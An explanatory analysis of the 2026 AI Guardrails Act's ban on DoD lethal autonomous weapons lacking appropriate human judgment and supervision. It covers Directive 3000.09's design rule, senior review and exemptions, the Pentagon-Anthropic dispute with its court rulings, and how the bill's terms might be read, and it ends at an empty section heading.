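# The AI Guardrails Act's limit on autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization

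## Why the bill was introduced, and the terms it depends on

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, S. 4113, is a U.S. Senate bill that would limit how the Department of Defense may use artificial intelligence. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced it on 17 March 2026 without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to that committee. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, found no companion bill in the House.

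The bill has three limits. The one covered here would bar the department from using lethal force through autonomous weapons unless people exercise a certain degree of judgment and supervision. The other two would keep AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons and restrict how AI is used to monitor or target people in the United States. The bill still supports military use of AI. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" the technology.

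### Who picks the target

The bill does not define "autonomous weapon system", but it cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which sorts weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the looser terms humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. A small tank-hunting drone with a camera and an explosive charge can illustrate all the categories.

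Suppose first that the operator watches the drone's video, spots a tank, marks it and orders the attack. Software may do everything after that, including keeping the camera on the tank, steering, and setting off the charge even if the radio link drops. The drone is still a *semi-autonomous* weapon, with a human "in the loop", because it engages only a target that a person has selected. "Fire and forget" guided missiles already in service are also semi-autonomous.

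Now suppose the operator sends the same drone to search a valley for tanks. Its software compares the camera images with what it has been trained to recognize as a tank, selects a match and strikes. The operator chose the valley and the type of target, but the software chose the specific target. The drone is therefore an *autonomous* weapon, meaning that once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If nobody can call it off, the human is "out of the loop".

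A video link and an abort button make the drone an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon, with the human "on the loop". The software still picks the tank, but the operator can watch it do so and stop the attack. Unlike a semi-autonomous drone, which attacks only when ordered to, this drone attacks if the operator does nothing.

As the Congressional Research Service points out, the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude drone can be autonomous, and a very sophisticated one can be semi-autonomous. A machine can also change categories, for instance when jamming cuts the link its operator was using to supervise it.

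### A policy and a law

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Defense Department order. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023. It binds officers and officials down the chain of command, but the department's leaders can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. A statute has to pass both chambers and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It also binds the secretary of defense, who can set it aside only where the statute allows.

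The difference matters in practice because the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media, in *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. It could therefore waive a rule that slows delivery if the rule exists only in a directive, but not if it is in an act of Congress.

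Congress has so far legislated less on the directive's substance than on related matters such as notification. A 2023 law obliges the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but it gives Congress no power to stop the change. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

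That notification duty came in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defense policy. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, describes the NDAA as a "must-pass" bill, so senators often try to attach defense proposals to it that would struggle to pass alone.

The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order in September 2025. Hegseth and the court papers below use that name, while Slotkin's bill uses "Department of Defense".

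### The dispute with Anthropic

Slotkin's bill followed a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department used the model. The department cleared the company for Top Secret work with those restrictions in place, after 18 months of vetting.

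In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth extended the demand to all AI contractors in a memo on 9 January 2026, which the R Street Institute quotes in *Tech leader*. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two.

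The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. A supplier that agreed to any lawful use of its model would therefore have no contractual ground to object if the department put the model into such a weapon. A statute could restore a limit that the new contracts remove, because a use that Congress had forbidden would no longer be lawful.

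Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a mostly technical reason for refusing. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations. In a public statement on 26 February he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". This argument weakens as the models improve. Anthropic also gave the court a reason that does not depend on the technology, which was that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its deeply held values.

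The Pentagon's response was mostly about who decides how the military uses Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive defense systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

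Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing that the company had tried to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Michael set out the security case in a four-page memo, arguing that AI models are easy to manipulate and that a hostile supplier might disable or alter one during a military operation. In a later declaration, he added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. This is the Pentagon's best point, because a commander in combat can hardly wait for a software company to respond, even if the red lines themselves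 are sensible.

The fear of sabotage looks less well supported. The California court had undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policies. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on draft contract language.

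### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond what the first law allows. The court noted that Congress wrote that law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

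Anthropic lost in Washington, at least for now, when a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

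The judges' questions in May had suggested as much. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability was also Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the judges took it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude.

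Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

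The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so whoever wins, they will not decide how much human involvement a lethal weapon needs. Even the California court, which sided with Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. If one company refuses to let its model guide autonomous weapons, the department can buy from another, but a statute would bind the department whatever software it bought.

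### Slotkin's case for a law

Some senators had called for Congress to step in before the deadline ran out. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, thought Congress needed to "weigh in" on a tool that could produce mass surveillance, Axios reported in *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Gary Peters, Slotkin's fellow Michigan Democrat, raised "the potential use of lethal force without a human in the loop". Taken literally, his concern covers both versions of the drone that chooses which tank to attack, including the one with an abort button.

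Slotkin introduced her bill less than three weeks later. "It's our responsibility to legislate this," she told NBC News, complaining that Congress gave more attention to things like Greenland. In remarks quoted in Inside Telecom's *Washington Draws Red Lines on Military AI Guardrails*, she also argued that the Pentagon had been able to go after Anthropic and would now spend a year and untold millions of dollars "ripping out" the company's models from classified systems. That expense is a weak reason for this bill, which has no rule on how the Pentagon treats its suppliers, but it suggests why she would rather have Congress set the limits than leave them to contract talks.

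Senator Elissa Slotkin's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), presents the bill as a set of "left and right limits", a military term for the edges of the arc in which a soldier may fire. It also calls for winning the AI race against China and mentions a recent Armed Services hearing at which Slotkin pressed Trump administration nominees on the use of AI.

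The one-page summary from Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act*, gives the fuller reasoning. It argues that the military should speed up its adoption of AI that it has verified and validated, but that people should keep some command decisions "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", because those decisions are too risky and consequential for machines. This position rests on accountability, since the level at which the military places authority to use lethal force determines who answers for the order. It differs from Amodei's technical argument because a more reliable model would meet his objection but would not provide a person to hold responsible.

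Good Morning America reported that the bill's requirements "align closely" with Anthropic's demands. They cover the same subjects but differ on weapons. Anthropic refused to supply its models for any fully autonomous weapons, while the bill would allow autonomous weapons to kill with enough human judgment and supervision.

Slotkin's descriptions of the bill leave unclear how much human involvement it requires. According to the press release, the bill would ban the department from "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization". In the same release, Slotkin promises that a human "is involved" when such weapons fire. The one-page summary describes humans "dictating the left and right parameters" of lethal force. In the earlier example of an operator who sends a drone into a valley to find and destroy tanks, the operator has set the parameters and is plainly involved. Whether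 the operator has authorized the strike on a particular tank depends on whether approving the mission is enough or that attack needs its own approval. Defining "human authorization" would not settle what the bill requires, because the phrase appears nowhere in it. The bill instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive.

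## What Pentagon policy already requires

That phrase has been in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, since the first version in 2012, and the department kept it when it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, but the 2023 text was current when Slotkin introduced her bill.

### A rule about design

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "be designed to allow commanders and operators" to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a design rule, which a weapon meets if it lets people exercise that judgment, whether as commanders or as operators. The rule does not set when they must exercise it, and nothing else in the directive requires a person to approve each shot.

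The rest of the directive supports this reading. It sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and that procedure would have no purpose if an operator had to approve every attack.

A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to send the drone to search a valley for tanks, knowing what its software can recognize, how long it will fly and whether civilians live there. The directive leaves open whether that is enough judgment to be "appropriate."

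The directive does require the drone to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the directive's 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department therefore cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and geography.

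The policy also requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, so they could not simply send the tank-hunting drone after soldiers on foot.

### What "appropriate" means

Much of the official explanation comes from United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, where other delegations favored the phrase "meaningful human control". In a US statement on 11 April 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) objected that this phrase was subjective and hard to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.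 According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reported on the 2016 talks, the US delegation also argued that no "one size fits all" standard would work.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the same talks, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. For example, the Phalanx gun on Navy ships and the Aegis and Patriot missile defenses can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

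The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can also improve judgment by freeing the operator from basic tasks. The paper compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on the same ground. In both cases, a person has judged that the whole area is a lawful target.

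Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, takes "appropriate human judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies this to several weapons:

- On the Phalanx, a commander authorizes the ship's defense and an operator switches the gun to automatic when there are too many threats to track by hand.
- A future air-to-air missile might use AI to find its own target after launch, with nobody able to call it back. Horowitz still sees human judgment in the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to launch.
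- A future autonomous aircraft might hunt enemy bombers. The commander who approved the mission would be responsible for what it attacked.
- An autonomous tank would probably need much closer oversight and a narrower mission, because ground combat presents it with so many different situations and targets.

On this reading, the drone in the valley could comply even if no one approved the strike on a particular tank. But the 2018 paper's example of the reflexive operator suggests that a commander's signature on a mission order is not enough if the commander doesn't understand what the weapon will do. Compliance then depends on how much people knew and thought about before they acted, which is hard for an outsider to check.

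Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The group prefers the word "control", which covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Reaching Critical Will similarly found it unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack required.

The government has a good reason not to require the same level of human judgment for every weapon, since a rule strict enough for an autonomous tank could make the Phalanx useless against a salvo of missiles. But that does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish different levels for different kinds of weapon. The complaint about who decides is only partly right. The directive names the officials who must check for appropriate judgment in weapons that need senior review and makes the armed services responsible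 for the rest, but it gives neither group a standard to apply.

### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

Some duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they undergo senior review. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers manually.

The armed services must test each weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. For the drone, this might mean testing it against decoys and jamming. Testers must also confirm that any AI is robust and that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Changes made after the weapon is fielded need testing too, and the service that owns it must watch for new conditions that require more tests.

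The Department of Defense's stated goal is to reduce "unintended engagements", which include accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces, to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The 2018 paper adds that even an attack on an authorized target could count as unintended if the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire after the authorization. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

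The weapon's interface must be easy for operators to understand, show which actions the operator will take and which the machine will take, and report the weapon's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review that training. The 2018 paper explains the concern by citing studies of accidents, including Patriot batteries shooting down friendly aircraft. The studies found that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent some of them.

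Weapons that use AI must also follow the five AI ethics principles the department adopted in 2020. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. The missile in Horowitz's example seems to conflict with this principle, because nobody could stop it after launch. He argues that the missile would involve enough human judgment but does not discuss the principle.

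Finally, the services must arrange a legal review of any weapon they intend to buy or modify. The review covers domestic and international law, especially the law of war. It applies to autonomous and other weapons alike, and Horowitz notes that every weapon has to be usable lawfully.

### Taking a weapon through senior review

A drone that chooses which tanks to attack also needs approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews require approval from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first also requires approval from the under secretary for research and engineering, and the second from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

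The first review comes fairly late, because formal development of major programs begins only at "Milestone B". For other programs, it begins after a preliminary design review at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology. Engineers can therefore research, prototype and experiment with the drone without senior approval. But the directive counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding, which requires the second review.

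The service developing the drone sends its request to the under secretary for policy. A working group of officials from across the department, including lawyers, testers and AI specialists, advises the people who decide. Before formal development, they must verify seven things:

1. The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the military plans to use the drone.
2. The drone will keep within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask the operator for input.
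3. Its design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets.
4. Its safety features and protections against tampering and cyberattack minimize failures.
5. The service has a plan to test it under realistic conditions.
6. The service has a plan to make its AI consistent with the ethics principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the officials must make seven more findings, and plans are no longer enough. They need a demonstration that the equipment and training allow appropriate judgment, and tests of how the drone performs under realistic conditions. The service must also have shown that it can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The safety protections must be in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they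 can understand, and the AI must conform to the ethics principles. Lawyers must have finished a full legal review.

Approval covers a particular use of the weapon. The drone would need both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed substantially from what the officials had approved. That could happen if the Army later retrained it to recognize missile launchers or wanted to use it in a city.

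### Exemptions and the waiver

The department exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a drone that attacks only a tank its operator has marked;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by targeting equipment;
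- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Weapons exempt from review must still meet the testing, training, interface and legal requirements. Program staff must also record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre likens this to adding a box to check, which should keep a weapon from missing a required review because nobody asked whether it needed one.

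An abort button would not by itself exempt the tank-hunting drone, because it seeks out targets and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. But "defending" may be interpreted broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a defense news site, that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. For example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and, if it wandered near enemy tanks, could fight them. As the site notes, enemy tanks usually have people in them, so a weapon limited to attacking equipment can still kill people.

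The text gives some support to this worry. The exemption for defending crewed bases and vehicles covers only "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit, as Scharre also noticed.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the officials who conduct them asks. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers the two reviews and their findings, but not the basic design rule, the testing duties or the services' own duty to arrange legal reviews, which are in other parts of the directive. But those requirements are only policy, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them.

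### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No test for when a new review is due | New reviews if the changes are substantial enough |
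| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles on the spot | Also networked defenses located elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review | Explicitly outside the waiver | No explicit exception |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No equivalent sentence |
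| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks |

The Pentagon announced in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that "the core of the directive remains unchanged." This is fair on human judgment. The central sentence is the same except that "will" replaced "shall", and an official told campaigners that this change only followed the department's style guide.

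Scharre considers the definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, which once left room to argue about how broad a group could be. Under the 2023 text, the group cannot be a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A developer therefore could not call the valley drone semi-autonomous just because its operator had "selected" every tank of one model. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still sees a need to update the definitions.

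Other changes loosened the policy, though some matter less than the wording suggests. The new waiver clause no longer protects legal review, so the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' check that the review has taken place, but the services still have a separate duty to arrange one. The sentence on lost communications has also gone, but a drone designed to start choosing targets when its radio link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless one of the other exemptions applied.

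The wider exemption for defensive weapons is a more substantial change. Scharre notes that people in the same place as a malfunctioning weapon could shut it down by hand. Under the 2023 text, a base's defenses can be elsewhere on a network and still be exempt from senior review. Breaking Defense warns that a weapon might keep firing after its remote supervisor lost contact, which could save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before an attack but lead to deaths if the weapon had malfunctioned.

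Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon removed the word "control" in several places, including from a passage about unauthorized people taking over a weapon. A Pentagon official said the department removed the word for "technical accuracy", because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The group also fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" leaves out civilian harm from damage to objects the weapon did not target. That objection is weaker, because the full definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

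### A policy that people mistake for a ban

Neither the 2012 directive nor its update bans any type of autonomous weapon. If a particular weapon needs senior review and fails, the department may not develop or field it, but another weapon of the same type could pass. The 2012 directive was therefore not a moratorium, although Human Rights Watch once called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", as Kahn (2023) recounts in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*.

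Some senior officers also misunderstood the policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, claimed that a person had to be "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, thought the policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Gregory Allen, who quotes both in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), writes that no such requirement exists. The directive did not even require senior review for the kind of defensive weapons Pelini worked on.

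In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not had to put any weapon through senior review. The site reasoned that either no program had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review. When campaigners asked about reviews at a briefing on 30 January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. As of March 2023, Kahn had found no evidence that any review had taken place.

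The absence of applicants is weak evidence of how strictly officials would review a weapon, though Allen takes it as perhaps the strongest proof that the review is demanding. His own examples suggest that officers did not apply because they thought the weapons were forbidden. The 2012 directive also did not make clear where to send a request, which the 2023 version fixed. Many existing defensive weapons were exempt, and experimental ones had not reached the stage at which they needed approval.

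There appears to be no public count from after the 2023 rewrite. That November, Bajak (2023) suggested in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a new Pentagon program might lead to earlier decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A further law, the NDAA for fiscal 2026, requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them.

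## What the bill's clause prohibits

In the U.S. Senate text of Slotkin's bill, the lethal-force clause, subsection (b)(3), bars the Department of Defense from using artificial intelligence for the "employment of lethal force" by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It also requires "all other uses" of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Both rules apply only to the department, so they would not stop the CIA from using the same weapon.

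### Authorization and judgment

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office promises that humans would authorize "when and how" autonomous weapons fire. Press coverage also used the office's phrase "without human authorization", for example in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

Authorization is an act, such as signing an order or pressing a button, while judgment refers to how well someone has thought about the decision. A commander can authorize an attack with very little judgment, so requiring authorization does not prohibit the same conduct as requiring judgment.

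*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by retired Army lieutenant general Eric Wesley and defense technology executive Aaron Poynton, illustrates the difference with an example. It was written about a House bill but fits Slotkin's just as well. In it, a commander sends out an autonomous weapon for one hour to attack enemy armored vehicles. The commander sets the boundaries of the area, the rules of engagement, the characteristics of a valid target, the software's minimum confidence level, and how to abort. The weapon then picks the vehicles itself and records everything it does.

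If "human authorization" means approving each target, the commander breaks the rule when the weapon fires at a vehicle nobody has approved. But if approving the mission is enough, the commander complies by giving the order, even if they signed it without reading it.

The bill's wording requires that someone have exercised an appropriate level of judgment and that there be appropriate supervision, so the order alone is not enough. The commander in the example would probably meet the judgment requirement, at least as the Pentagon has explained the term, because the limits reflect thought about where, when and what to attack. A commander who launched the same weapon without knowing what its software classifies as an armored vehicle probably would not meet it.

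The text is therefore weaker than the press release in that it does not require a person to approve each target, but stronger in that a person's approval does not automatically satisfy it. Wesley and Poynton imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target that the software has already found and classified. This operator authorizes the strike with hardly any judgment, and they write that the click may "become a ritual".

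The ban would also be oddly drafted if it required a person to approve each target. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Requiring a person to select every target would therefore bar autonomous weapons from ever killing while operating autonomously, and Slotkin could have written that ban more simply. The phrase "without appropriate levels" makes sense only if autonomous weapons may sometimes kill when those levels are met.

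Other drafters have been more specific. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, so approval is only one of the options. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the AI policy group ARI, proposes a firmer rule that would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon made a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses. An investigator could use the weapon's logs to check compliance with a five-second rule, but not with a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. However, five seconds may be too short for an operator to do much more than click.

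### What "supervision" adds

The directive's central standard mentions only judgment. Slotkin added "and supervision", and the bill does not explain the word.

The Department of Defense directive uses the related term "operator-supervised" for weapons whose operators can stop an attack. If supervision means the same thing in the bill, someone would have to watch the weapon during its hour-long mission and be able to stop it. The abort procedures in Wesley and Poynton's example might be enough if the radio link held. The future air-to-air missile that Horowitz describes would not meet this requirement, because nobody could call it back after launch.

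But supervision can be looser than that. A battalion commander supervises patrols that are out of sight, mostly by giving orders beforehand and reading reports afterward. The phrase "appropriate levels of" also seems to cover both judgment and supervision, so the Pentagon could argue that very little supervision is appropriate for a fast missile.

It would be harder to argue that no supervision is appropriate, because a ban on acting "without" supervision implies that some is required. Courts also generally avoid readings that make a word redundant, and "supervision" would add nothing to "judgment" if the decision to launch a weapon counted as supervising it.

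Slotkin's clause makes supervision a condition of using lethal force, but that condition may not survive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate's draft defense bill would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't mention supervision. Liang reported that the draft also requires weapons to allow for supervision and include a way to intervene, but that rule covers how weapons work. A drone with an abort button could meet a design rule and still violate Slotkin's ban if it used lethal force while nobody was watching it.

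### Lethal force

The ban covers only lethal force, while the directive applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". An autonomous system that jams enemy radar would fall outside the ban, though the compliance rule would still apply if the system used AI.

The bill does not define lethal force either. Destroying a tank with its crew inside clearly qualifies, but shooting down an uncrewed aircraft is less clear. If lethal force means force meant to kill, as the press release's phrase "to kill" suggests, the ban would not cover a weapon that its commander aimed only at empty machines. If it means force capable of killing, the ban would cover almost any missile or bomb. The broader meaning seems more sensible, because the weapon's software might be wrong about whether anyone is inside.

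### Only artificial intelligence

The words introducing the bill's limits prohibit certain ways of "using artificial intelligence", so an autonomous weapon that contains no AI is outside the whole clause, including the compliance rule. The directive covers autonomous weapons whatever software they run, and adds duties for those with AI.

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2021 law, found in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022). AI is a "machine-based system" that, for objectives people have defined, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition adds that such systems use inputs from machines and people to do three things:

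- perceive an environment;
- turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis;
- use "model inference" to work out options for information or action.

The drone that searches a valley for tanks easily fits the definition. Its camera perceives the valley, and its software turns the images into a map of the objects there, then uses that map to infer that one shape is a tank to attack.

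A simpler drone might fly toward any radar signal that matches a list its programmers wrote. It would make a decision that influences the real world, as the definition requires. It is debatable whether comparing a signal with a list counts as making a model and drawing an inference from it. The drone would not fall outside the definition just because it never learns, since the same law defines machine learning separately, as one application of AI.

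Experts disagree about what to call such software. ARI says the Aegis and Patriot air defenses run on "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes", and contrasts them with modern models, which engineers train rather than program. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that older autonomous weapons often use "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI", a common name for programs built on hand-written rules. Neither was interpreting the bill, but a dispute over its meaning might follow the same lines.

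The definition was not made for weapons. Its opening closely follows a definition reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* and adopted by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Slotkin could instead have used a definition from the US defense act for fiscal 2019. As quoted in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, it includes any artificial system that works in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". The radar-hunting drone would probably qualify, even with its simple code, because it operates on a battlefield without much oversight. That definition would have been a better fit for a clause about human involvement in autonomous weapons.

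In another respect, the ban is broad because it does not require the AI to choose the target. A drone that used AI to navigate a valley and a fixed rule to pick its target might still be using AI in the employment of lethal force.

### A weapon the bill does not define

AI is the only term the bill defines. The directive cited in the bill's compliance rule defines "autonomous weapon system", but only "for the purpose of this directive", and the bill cites the directive as a rule to follow, not as a source of definitions.

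The choice of definition matters most for weapons with an abort button. The directive counts them as autonomous, but others use the term more narrowly. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as ones that "detect and target without human intervention". If the bill covered only weapons that nobody could override, the clause would not apply to a supervised drone, even if its operator watched it carelessly. The supervision requirement would also make little sense, since it would apply only to weapons that nobody could supervise in real time. The bill therefore probably uses the directive's definition, though its text doesn't settle the matter.

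### All other uses, from development to deployment

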